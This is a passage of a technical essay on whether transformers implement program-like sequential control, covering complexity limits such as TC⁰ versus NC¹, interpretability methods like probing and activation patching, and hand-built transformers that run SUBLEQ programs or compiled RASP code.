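# Whether Transformers Implement Sequential Control Structures That Interpretability Can Identify

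## How a conventional computer and a transformer order their steps

The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models. It passes text through a fixed stack of layers and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the *weights*, to improve these predictions. The procedure that leads from text to prediction is implicit in the weights rather than written out by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda likens the work to turning a compiled program back into source code.

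Ordinary source code lists steps in order, and the processor that runs it keeps a record of which step comes next. A transformer has no such record built in and does most of its work in parallel. Yet transformers solve many problems that people and computers solve one step at a time, such as doing arithmetic, following variables through a program and answering questions that depend on the answers to other questions. They may do this with internal counterparts of a program's steps, memory and branches, or by quite different means. The way each machine orders its work affects what such counterparts could look like and where researchers should search for them.

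### The fetch-execute cycle

A processor runs a program by repeating a short loop, the *fetch-execute cycle*. The program sits in memory as a list of instructions at numbered addresses, alongside the data it works on. The *program counter*, a register (a small, fast store inside the processor), holds the address of the next instruction. Dive into Systems' *The von Neumann Architecture* divides each round into four stages. The control unit fetches the instruction at that address and moves the counter to the next one. It then decodes the instruction to find the operation and the data, the arithmetic unit executes the operation, and the control unit stores the result. UNSW's *Fetch-Execute Cycle* condenses the loop into pseudocode that reads the instruction at the counter's address, adds one to the counter, stops if the instruction is a halt, and otherwise executes it.

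The scheme goes back to a 1946 report to the US Army by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* proposed a control unit that would normally go from place n in memory to place n + 1. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann also wanted the machine to repeat a group of instructions, sometimes a number of times that depended on the results so far. For this they added a "conditional transfer order", which selects one of two routines according to the sign of a number.

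Burks and his co-authors remarked that a machine could do without a multiplication circuit, because multiplication is an ordered series of additions. The four-line program below multiplies 5 by 2 by repeated addition. Register A starts at 2 and holds the number of additions left to do. Memory cell 10 starts at 0 and holds the running total.

- Line 0: add 5 to cell 10.
- Line 1: subtract 1 from A.
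- Line 2: if A is not 0, jump to line 0.
- Line 3: halt.

| Cycle | Line executed | Program counter afterwards | Register A afterwards | Cell 10 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 (jumps) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 (does not jump) | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

In cycle 3, fetching line 2 raised the counter to 3, and the jump then replaced that value with 0. Teaching notes from Canisius explain that a jump is a write to the program counter. Cycles 3 and 6 ran the same instruction, and only the number in A determined whether the program looped again or stopped. Modern processors overlap instructions and run some out of order to save time, but they make the results match this one-at-a-time order.

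### The forward pass

A transformer's unit of work is the *forward pass*, one run of the input through all the layers. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector begins the *residual stream* at that token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. The numbers a model computes between input and output are its *activations*.

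Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, several *attention heads* work side by side, and each moves information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i. The comparisons become weights that add up to 1, and the head uses them to mix the values. Leaving out a scaling constant, and writing x(i) for the residual stream at position i and Q, K, V and O for the head's four weight matrices:

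weight(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of [Q x(i)] · [K x(j)]

output(i) = O × the sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × V x(j)

The limit j ≤ i means that information travels only forwards through the text.

The other part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Each of its neurons measures how strongly the stream points in one direction, applies a simple nonlinear function to that number, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers* uses the dimensions of the 2020 model GPT-3: 96 layers, each with 96 heads and 49,152 neurons, and a residual stream of 12,288 numbers per token.

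After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the stream at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The scores at the final position give the model's prediction for the next token. To produce longer text, the software around the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

### Why a running state cannot pass from token to token forever

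Serial work can therefore happen across layers and across generated tokens. Within a forward pass, each layer uses the output of the layer before it, so the layers must run in order. During generation, each pass uses the token produced by the previous pass, so the passes must also run in order. When the text already exists, the model can process all its tokens in parallel, as it does in training.

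That parallelism depends on a restriction, which nostalgebraist explains for non-specialists in *information flow in transformers*. An attention head at a given depth can read only what earlier positions had computed by that same depth. When a model generates its hundredth token, it has already taken the other ninety-nine through all its layers, but the early layers working on the new token cannot read the later layers' results for those earlier tokens. If they could, the model would have to finish each token before starting the next, and training would lose its main advantage in speed.

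The restriction makes it hard to keep a running state. Suppose a model reads a list of changes to a variable and updates the value at each one, as the processor did with register A, so that the state s(t) after input x(t) is f(s(t − 1), x(t)). Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) show in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that s(t) has to sit at least one layer above s(t − 1). Whatever the first token's position computes in layer 1 can reach the second token's position in layer 2 at the earliest, and the updated value then reaches the third token in layer 3 and the fourth in layer 4. A four-layer model has no layer left for a fifth update. In general, L layers allow at most L updates by this route, however long the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) likewise notes that a single head could look at the previous token and apply one update, but the depth required would then grow with the length of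 the sequence.

*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem on generated programs of 100 random statements that set, increase, decrease and conditionally change a few variables. With three variables, a four-layer transformer got 33.7% right, while the paper's alternative design, in which every layer can read a summary of all the layers at earlier tokens, got 99.1%. Doubling the ordinary transformer to eight layers raised its score to 47.4% with three variables but lowered it from 37.5% to 29.1% with five, so a shortage of layers was probably not the only cause of its errors.

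A more recent experiment, in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), isolates the missing connection better. Zhang and colleagues divided eight layers between an ordinary parallel stack and a second stack that also receives the previous token's final state. They trained models to judge whether strings of up to 40 bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, then tested them on strings of 256 bits. Two versions of the new design scored 100%, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 50%, no better than guessing. In a second task, models trained on 32 swaps of five objects had to track the objects' order through 256 swaps. The best version of the new design reached 97%, and the ordinary transformer stayed below 1%. Without the feedback from token to token, the new design also fell to near chance on both tasks at lengths of 64 and above. Feeding the state back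 only once every four tokens still gave 99% on 64-bit strings, but it cut accuracy on 64 swaps from 100% to 20%. This may be because the outcome depends on the order of the swaps but not on the order of the bits.

Ordinary transformers have ways around the limit. A model can write its state down in the tokens it generates. Each token goes back in at the first layer, where every layer can use it, so *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, extends the model's serial capacity. A model can also combine updates in parallel. To find whether a string of n bits has an odd number of 1s, it can combine neighbouring bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finish in about log₂ n layers. Computer scientists call this an *associative scan*. In many cases the model does not need a running state, because it can use attention to retrieve the relevant fact from earlier text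 when a question requires it.

A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers several times. This gives it more levels, but Mozer and colleagues point out that the state still moves up at least one level with each update and eventually reaches the top. Training also does not always produce a method that fits into the available layers. Eight layers are enough for the pairwise method on 256 bits, yet the eight-layer transformer in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues did not learn a procedure that worked at that length. Complexity theory describes the limit that depth imposes more exactly, for models of fixed depth and inputs of any length.

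### Comparing the two machines

Burks and colleagues distinguished an all-purpose computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, from a special-purpose machine, whose instructions are part of its construction. A transformer's weights are closer to the built-in instructions, since they stay the same throughout a forward pass and apply in the same way at every position. A program in the 1946 design, by contrast, could alter its own instructions during a run, for instance by changing the address in an instruction so that the same code could work through a table of data. However, a transformer's prompt can contain a program. When a model works out what a piece of Python code would print, the text acts as the stored instructions and the weights act as the processor.

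Processors and transformers also access memory differently. A processor reads cell 10 because an instruction contains the number 10, whereas an attention head reads from positions whose keys match its query, and it usually blends several of them. Transformers also receive signals about token position, so a head can learn to look exactly one token back, which is close to using a numeric address. Transformers are more restricted in writing than in reading. A processor can overwrite any cell, but each layer of a transformer can only add to the residual stream at the position it is working on and cannot change an earlier one. If a text sets x to 5 and later to 6, the model can record the 6 at a later position, but the 5 remains where it was, so the model needs some way to attend to the right value.

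The processor in the trace carried out one line per cycle and did not run the other three. GPT-3 runs all 9,216 of its heads and about 4.7 million neurons on every token, whether or not the task needs them. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, are a partial exception. In either case, a transformer cannot perform one step instead of another by leaving most of its machinery idle, as a processor does. It has to keep the contributions of the unneeded parts small or not use them in later layers.

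In June 2022 Olah compared neural networks with compiled software in more detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The weights correspond to the program binary, the architecture to the processor or virtual machine that runs it, the activations to memory, and a single neuron or direction in activation space to a variable. The analogy is appealing because an engineer can understand a large program without testing it on every possible input, since the code is a finite description of everything it does. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does. An engineer working on a binary has to discover which parts of memory hold which variables, and Olah considers the equivalent task for neural networks arguably the central one.

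Olah admits that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a network's memory does not divide neatly into variables. A larger gap, for the question of control, is that his comparison includes no equivalent of a program counter or a branch. A binary consists of separate instructions with documented meanings, only some of which run on a given input, whereas a weight matrix has no such divisions. Made of Bugs, a blog by an engineer then on Anthropic's interpretability team, instead compares the layers to instructions and the weights to operands, the data that instructions work on. On that view, every transformer with the same architecture runs the same program, which repeats attention then MLP and has no branches. On Olah's view, any branches must be somewhere in the weights. Researchers have to find out by experiment which description suits a particular model.

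Philosophers and cognitive scientists had a related dispute long before transformers. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical view that complex thoughts contain simpler ones as parts and that mental processes operate on those parts, much as a program operates on symbols. They argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" because the two thoughts share parts. Connectionists model the mind with networks of simple units, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such a network either lacks these parts and leaves the ability unexplained, or has them and merely implements a classical symbol system. Paul Smolensky replied that one vector can bind words to their roles without storing them as separate symbols. David Chalmers trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones by working on compressed vectors without unpacking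 the words. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that parts which exist only implicitly in a vector cannot cause anything. Interpretability researchers can now test that objection on particular models by changing the component of a vector that supposedly carries one part and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

### The five features of sequential control

The trace of the four-line program has five features that a transformer may share. A correct answer is weak evidence for any of them, because the model could have memorized it or reached it by a parallel shortcut. Better evidence comes from studying the model's internals, mostly by changing them and observing the effect.

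| Feature | What it means | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered intermediate results | The model computes one result and uses it to compute the next. | Changing the intermediate result changes the later ones as the procedure predicts. | The final answer stays the same when the intermediate result changes. |
| Addressable memory | An internal *pointer* says where a value is, separately from the value itself. | Redirecting the pointer makes the model retrieve whatever is at the new place. | The model carries the value itself along, and researchers find no separate pointer. |
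| State update | A new value takes the place of the old one in later steps. | After an edit to the current value, later updates build on the edited value. | The model holds no current value and works out the answer from the whole history at the end. |
| Place marker | An internal variable records which step of the procedure is current. | Changing the variable makes the model carry out a different step on the same data. | The step depends only on the visible text or the token's position. |
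| Conditional choice | A computed value selects the next step, or tells the model to stop. | Changing the tested value sends the model down the other branch, including the branch's later steps. | The model works out both branches every time and then selects a finished result. |

Ordered intermediate results are the easiest to find, because any deep network has a form of them. Layer 20 works on what layers 1 to 19 produced, and the architecture fixes that order before training begins. In an electronic adder that passes a carry from one digit to the next, each step also depends on the one before it, but the adder does not select its next operation. Control requires an internal variable that does. Researchers can test for one by changing only that variable, keeping the data the same, and checking whether a different operation follows.

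Attention lets a transformer choose at run time which information to use, because where a head reads from depends on the content of the text. But choosing an operation's input is different from choosing the operation, much as an instruction that reads from a computed address differs from a jump. The clearest opportunity for control is in generation, where each token the model produces becomes part of the next pass's input and a special end-of-text token stops the process. Even there, the model may keep track of its place through the text instead of an internal marker, since a model that has just written "Step 3" can read that text to find its place. The architecture does allow an internal marker, since researchers have built transformers by hand with a working program counter, but this doesn't show whether training produces one.

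### Three ways to look inside a model

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations. In Belinkov's notation (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021), the probe g learns to map f_l(x), the model's activations at layer l for input x, to a property z. For the multiplication program, z might be the value of register A after each line. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version and found that the classes in the networks it studied became easier to separate with each deeper layer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it cannot show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, urges caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone.

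The *logit lens* applies a model's unembedding to the activations at an intermediate layer, which shows how the model would rank possible next tokens if it had to choose at that point. It needs no extra training. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the activations for "Tower" at layer 20 rank "France" first and "Paris" third. In a workshop they ran, one participant gave a model the pairs man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress, and then "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". These rankings suggest what the model has computed by a given layer, but a later layer may change them, and information that the model needs may never appear as a word. The method also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the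 Tuned Lens* (2023) reports no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B in its example.

*Activation patching* changes the computation instead of only reading it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and then observing the effect on the output. It is also called interchange intervention or causal tracing. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activations for "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris, so those activations were enough to produce the other answer in that setting. If the answer had stayed the same, the relevant information would have been somewhere else. In the multiplication program, we could patch a run in which A starts at 2 by overwriting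 the activations that supposedly hold A with those from a run in which A starts at 1. If the model uses these activations to count its rounds, it should leave the loop one round early and answer 5 instead of 10.

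## What theory says about serial computation in transformers

A transformer with L layers can update a running state at most L times in one forward pass. A method that doesn't update the state step by step might still reach the same answers in a fixed number of layers, regardless of the text's length. Complexity theorists study this possibility by treating the forward pass as a circuit.

### The forward pass as a shallow circuit

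A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Gates at the same depth can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence. Since each circuit handles only one input length, theorists study families with a separate circuit for each length n.

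*TC⁰* is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1 (or, for some gates, at most k). *NC¹* is the corresponding class for circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth may grow in proportion to log n. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, because two-input gates can do the same counting in logarithmic depth.

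In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each layer compares, multiplies and adds numbers, and threshold circuits can do all of this in constant depth. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but adds no layers.

The theorem assumes that the model stores numbers with about log n bits of precision, where n is the number of tokens in the text. This is enough to identify any token's position, but not enough to pack a long text into one vector. Earlier proofs that transformers could perform any computation relied on unlimited precision. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, which is stricter than log precision once the text is long enough. At ordinary lengths the difference is small, since 16 bits can number 65,536 positions.

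The circuits in the proof are also *uniform*, meaning that one program, using memory proportional to log n, can print the right circuit for every n. Without this condition, a family of circuits could have a different answer built in at each length, and some families would "solve" problems that no algorithm can. Uniformity lets theorists compare transformers with ordinary classes of algorithms. For example, if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time, then no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass.

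Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. They conjecture that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

### Shuffles of five objects

The standard example of a problem that seems to need serial work is the *word problem* for S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The input is a list of rearrangements, and the task is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying them all in order. A person would put five objects on a table and carry out the rearrangements one at a time. Tracing code that repeatedly swaps the values of five variables is a similar problem.

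A circuit can finish sooner than the person because it can combine neighbouring shuffles in parallel. This associative scan needs only about log₂ n rounds, which puts the problem in NC¹. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the problem is also *NC¹-complete*, meaning that a simple translation turns any problem in NC¹ into a list of shuffles. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve the S₅ problem, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹.

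Barrington's translation represents "true" by a shuffle that moves all five objects around a cycle, and "false" by leaving them where they are. Let shuffle a represent the truth of x, and shuffle b the truth of y. To compute "x and y", the list contains four entries: do a, do b, undo a, undo b. The entries for a take effect only if x is true, and those for b only if y is true. If x is false, doing and undoing b cancel out, and the same happens with a if y is false. If both are true, and a moves the objects around positions 1→2→3→4→5→1 and b around 1→3→5→4→2→1, the four entries together move them around 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is again a cycle through all five positions, so it can represent "true" in the next AND. NOT takes one extra shuffle. Each level of AND makes the list about four times longer, so a circuit of depth proportional to log n becomes a list whose length is a fixed power of n.

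The same trick fails for four objects. Nesting the pattern three levels deep always leaves the objects where they began, so true and false give the same result. Mathematicians call groups in which this happens *solvable*. Addition on a clock face is a simpler case, because the order of the additions doesn't matter, so the four entries cancel at the first level.

### Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ

If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no fixed-depth transformer with log precision can solve the S₅ problem at every length. Most theorists assume they are different, but nobody appears to have proved it. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, still listed the question as open on 10 August 2026. The entry also describes a possible route to a proof. A threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to tell whether the number of 1s in an n-bit input is odd, where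 c is about 2.41. Proving a bound of this form for an NC¹-complete problem, for every c above 1 at large enough depths, would show that the classes are different.

AI systems have since settled several well-known problems in complexity theory, but apparently not whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index dated 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles refers to TC⁰ and NC¹. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. Lance Fortnow judged in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

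*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports on the first proof that a nontrivial problem needs a Boolean circuit of more than linear size. The problem is deciding whether all the items in a list are different. A constant-depth circuit can compare every pair at once, so the problem is in TC⁰ and cannot separate TC⁰ from NC¹. Transformer research published in November 2026, including *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), still treats that separation as an assumption.

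The assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ matters for models with log precision. If a model with ordinary softmax attention stores every number in a fixed number of bits, known results show without this assumption that it cannot solve the S₅ word problem, or even parity, for inputs of unlimited length. A proof that TC⁰ equals NC¹ would therefore remove the known obstacle only for log-precision models, and it would not show that training could find a solution.

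### Parallel shortcuts

The theory also shows how much a transformer can do without working step by step. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. In 2023 Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed that transformers can match any such machine with far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. Each symbol defines a map from old states to new ones, and successive maps combine into a single map, so a transformer can use an associative scan to combine the maps in parallel.

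Transformers can simulate many automata with a constant number of layers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* explains which ones by comparing them to ways of updating a program variable. The constant-depth methods below apply to an idealized transformer with log precision, in which a head attends equally to all the positions that best match its query.

| Change to a variable | Example | Constant-depth method |
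|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Find the place where the text sets x. |
| Overwrite with a given value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Attend to the most recent assignment. |
| Change relative to the current value, within a fixed range | x = x + 5, wrapping around at a maximum | Add up the changes in parallel and take the remainder. |
| Swap among five or more variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | None exists if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. |

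In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published a theorem showing that every finite automaton can be broken down into basic components. One transformer layer is enough for overwriting, which requires finding the most recent assignment, and eight layers are enough for counting in a cycle of prime length, such as 2, 3 or 5. If an automaton's components involve only overwriting and counting in cycles, a transformer can handle them in successive blocks of layers, so the number of layers depends on the automaton and not on the length of the text. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, these are the only finite automata that the idealized transformer can match at every length. It is not known whether ordinary softmax attention with log precision can match all of them.

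A program can solve the odd-or-even problem by flipping a stored bit at each 1, but a transformer can solve it without such a bit. A head that attends equally to every token can measure what share of them are 1s, and later layers can convert that share into a count and find whether the count is odd.

### What extra layers and written steps add

If the number of layers can grow with log n, the associative scan works for every finite automaton, including the one that tracks five shuffled objects. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that logarithmic depth also suffices to tell whether a path connects two points in a network. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers can solve either problem at every input length. A looped transformer can get the extra depth by repeating its block more times on longer inputs.

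The required depth grows only logarithmically with length, so the limit may hardly matter in practice. Twenty rounds of combining pairs cover about a million shuffles. Even if each round takes several layers, a model with around a hundred layers has enough depth for very long texts. When such a model makes errors after a few thousand swaps, a shortage of layers alone does not explain them, and the model may not have learned the scan.

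Written tokens provide serial steps more directly. If the model writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, the next pass only has to apply one more shuffle, which a few layers can do. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can match any finite automaton if its chain of thought is proportional in length to the input. They also proved that a chain of only about log n tokens adds little, while chains of polynomial length are enough for every problem in P. Also in 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a related result by having the model evaluate a circuit one gate at a time and write each gate's output as a token.

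These proofs show that suitable weights exist. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) instead derives limits that apply to every transformer, however it was trained. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can achieve. A constant number of forward passes is still a shallow circuit, so a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling when its chain of thought is replaced with filler or a restatement of the question.

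For shuffles from A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, the ceiling on accuracy approaches random guessing, or about one in 60, as the list grows. This result also depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. He and colleagues also prove that a shallow circuit can recover the answer from the question and the completed chain as accurately as the model does. A model that succeeds on a long A₅ problem must therefore do its serial work while writing the chain, even if the text is not a readable or faithful account of its reasoning. In their experiments, small transformers without a chain handled longer lists when they had more layers.

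Older proofs about chain of thought mostly simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time. This is slow for ordinary algorithms because reaching a distant cell can take as many moves as there are cells in between. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a machine with numbered memory cells, registers and a program counter, which tracks the current instruction. After each instruction, the model writes out the addresses that changed and their new values, including the program counter's. Each instruction takes roughly (log n)² tokens for algorithms that run in polynomial time, or log n without multiplication, whereas going through a Turing machine can square the total number of steps. The proofs cover transformers whose width grows slowly with the input, transformers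 that pass vectors instead of words from one step to the next, and transformers with an added recurrent layer, but not an ordinary fixed-width transformer that writes words.

A transformer that can perform a computation in theory may not do so reliably in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also reports tests of four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. All four did well on programs that only set or overwrote variables with given values. On programs that incremented or swapped variables, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

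### What the limits mean for interpretability

The constructions suggest how researchers could tell a parallel shortcut from a step-by-step update. In the shortcuts from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, the last layer at each token contains the correct state up to that point. A probe would find what looks like a register being updated, although the model never computed one state from the previous one. If researchers changed the state at token 20, the states at tokens 21 and 22 should change to match in a model that updates step by step. In the shortcut they should stay the same, because no later token reads the last layer at token 20. An associative scan should instead produce summaries of two, four and then eight tokens at successive depths.

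Merrill and Sabharwal propose threshold circuits as a formal language for the mechanisms that interpretability researchers extract. Every gate in such a circuit runs on every input, but the circuit can still keep track of the current step in a program. For example, a processor running for a fixed number of cycles has an equivalent circuit without loops, in which some signals represent the program counter.

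The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may easily solve a hard problem when the input is short. A model of GPT-3's depth has enough layers to apply ten shuffles one by one. It could also combine them in four rounds, or use memorized results for common sequences. Failure on ten thousand shuffles would not show which method the model uses on ten.

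Training may not find a short method even when one exists. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* trained models with 275 million parameters on programs of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on programs of up to 64,000. In theory, a fixed-precision transformer can handle programs that set each variable only once, but the trained transformers failed on longer programs of this kind. Those with rotary embedding, a common method of encoding position, worked up to about ten times the training length, while those with no position encoding began to fail as soon as programs exceeded the training length. Recurrent models of the same size stayed accurate at every length tested. On programs with swaps, the transformers did not fully learn even the lengths they had trained on.

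## Transformers built by hand to run programs

The theorems about TC⁰ limit what a fixed stack of layers can do in one pass. If the output goes back in as input, the same layers can carry out one step per pass, for as many steps as a program needs. Several researchers have used this to build transformers that run programs, setting the weights by hand or with a compiler instead of training them. The designer of such a *compiled transformer* knows where every variable is, so these models show exactly what a program counter or a branch can look like inside a transformer.

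### A looped transformer with a program counter

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, designed a transformer that executes one instruction per forward pass and then takes its output as its next input. It has only one type of instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number in cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, the transformer goes to instruction c. Otherwise it goes to the next instruction. With enough memory, SUBLEQ alone is enough to write any program.

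The input is a grid of numbers in which each column corresponds to a token in a language model. Some columns form the memory and hold one number each. Others hold the program, with one instruction per column, written as three addresses a, b and c. The remaining columns are a scratchpad for the program counter and the numbers the machine is currently working on.

Every memory and instruction column also carries a position code, which is its column number in binary with −1 written for 0. Column 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is (+1, −1, +1). The program counter and the addresses inside instructions use the same codes, so attention can look up an address by using the code in the counter as the query and the columns' position codes as the keys. Two identical three-bit codes have a dot product of 3, and any two different ones have a dot product of 1 or less. If the softmax is steep enough, nearly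 all the attention that leaves the scratchpad goes to the matching column.

Suppose a small machine of this type has seven columns. Column 0 is the scratchpad, and columns 1, 2 and 3 hold the numbers 3, 5 and 0. The other three hold a program that subtracts 3 from 5 until the result is no longer positive:

- Column 4: SUBLEQ(1, 2, 6) subtracts column 1 from column 2 and goes to 6 if the result is not positive.
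- Column 5: SUBLEQ(3, 3, 4) subtracts column 3 from itself. The result is always 0, so the machine always jumps back to 4.
- Column 6: SUBLEQ(3, 3, 6) jumps to itself for ever, which serves as a halt.

The counter starts at 4, and the first pass goes as follows.

1. The counter's code is (+1, −1, −1). Its dot product with the code of column 4 is 3, while columns 5 and 6 score 1 and the memory columns score −1 or −3. An attention head copies the instruction (1, 2, 6) from column 4 into the scratchpad.
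2. Two heads use the addresses 1 and 2 as queries and copy the numbers 3 and 5 into the scratchpad.
3. The MLPs turn 3 into −3 by flipping its bits and adding 1, and then add the result to 5. In four-bit binary this is 0101 + 1101, which gives 0010, or 2, once the overflowing bit drops off.
4. The 2 replaces the 5 in column 2.
5. An MLP computes a flag, which is 1 if the result is zero or negative and 0 if it is positive. Here the flag is 0.
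6. An MLP adds 1 to the counter to get 5, the address of the next instruction. The branch address, 6, is already in the scratchpad. The flag determines which of the two becomes the new counter.

The last step uses one formula for every bit of the address. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, and p(5) and p(6) are the codes of the two candidate addresses:

new counter = 2 ReLU(p(5) − flag) + 2 ReLU(p(6) − (1 − flag)) − 1

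No bit is larger than 1, so when the flag is 0, the second ReLU gives 0 for every bit and the formula returns the code for 5. When the flag is 1, the first ReLU gives 0 for every bit and the formula returns the code for 6.

| Pass | Column of the instruction | Subtraction | Column 2 afterwards | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 | 4 (jumps) |
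| 3 | 4 | 2 − 3 = −1 | −1 | 6 (jumps) |
| 4 | 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 | 6 (jumps to itself) |

The fourth step of the pass has to replace the old value in memory with a new one, but a transformer layer can only add to the residual stream. The memory column compares its own position code with the address in the scratchpad and, if they match, divides its attention equally between itself and the scratchpad. The head therefore returns the average of the old and new values. The MLP subtracts the old value from this average, doubles the result, and adds it to the old value, which gives the new value. With an old value of 5 and a new value of 2, the average is 3.5, and 5 + 2 × (3.5 − 5) = 2. The real machine does this on each bit separately. The scratchpad also has to read from columns that come after it, so in this design, unlike in a language model, every column can attend to every other.

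Softmax never gives exactly zero weight to the wrong columns, so each read and write leaves a small error. A final layer rounds every bit back to +1 or −1, which stops the errors from building up over many passes.

The SUBLEQ machine needs nine layers with two heads. Giannou and colleagues also describe a more flexible version whose instructions can call functions such as matrix multiplication. It needs nine layers plus the depth of its deepest function. With 13 layers, it can invert matrices or train a small neural network by gradient descent. A longer program adds columns to the input but no layers, and a longer run takes more passes through the network.

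The machine has both possible next addresses available in every pass, but the next pass fetches only the instruction at the chosen address. Changing the counter from 4 to 6 before the first pass would make the machine halt with 5 still in column 2, even though the data, the program and the weights were the same.

### Compiling readable programs into weights

The weights of the SUBLEQ machine work like a general-purpose processor, and the program is part of the input. A compiler can instead put the program into the weights. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced *RASP*, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer without normalization layers.

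A variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each token. RASP has two main types of operation. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks which positions each one should read, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions.

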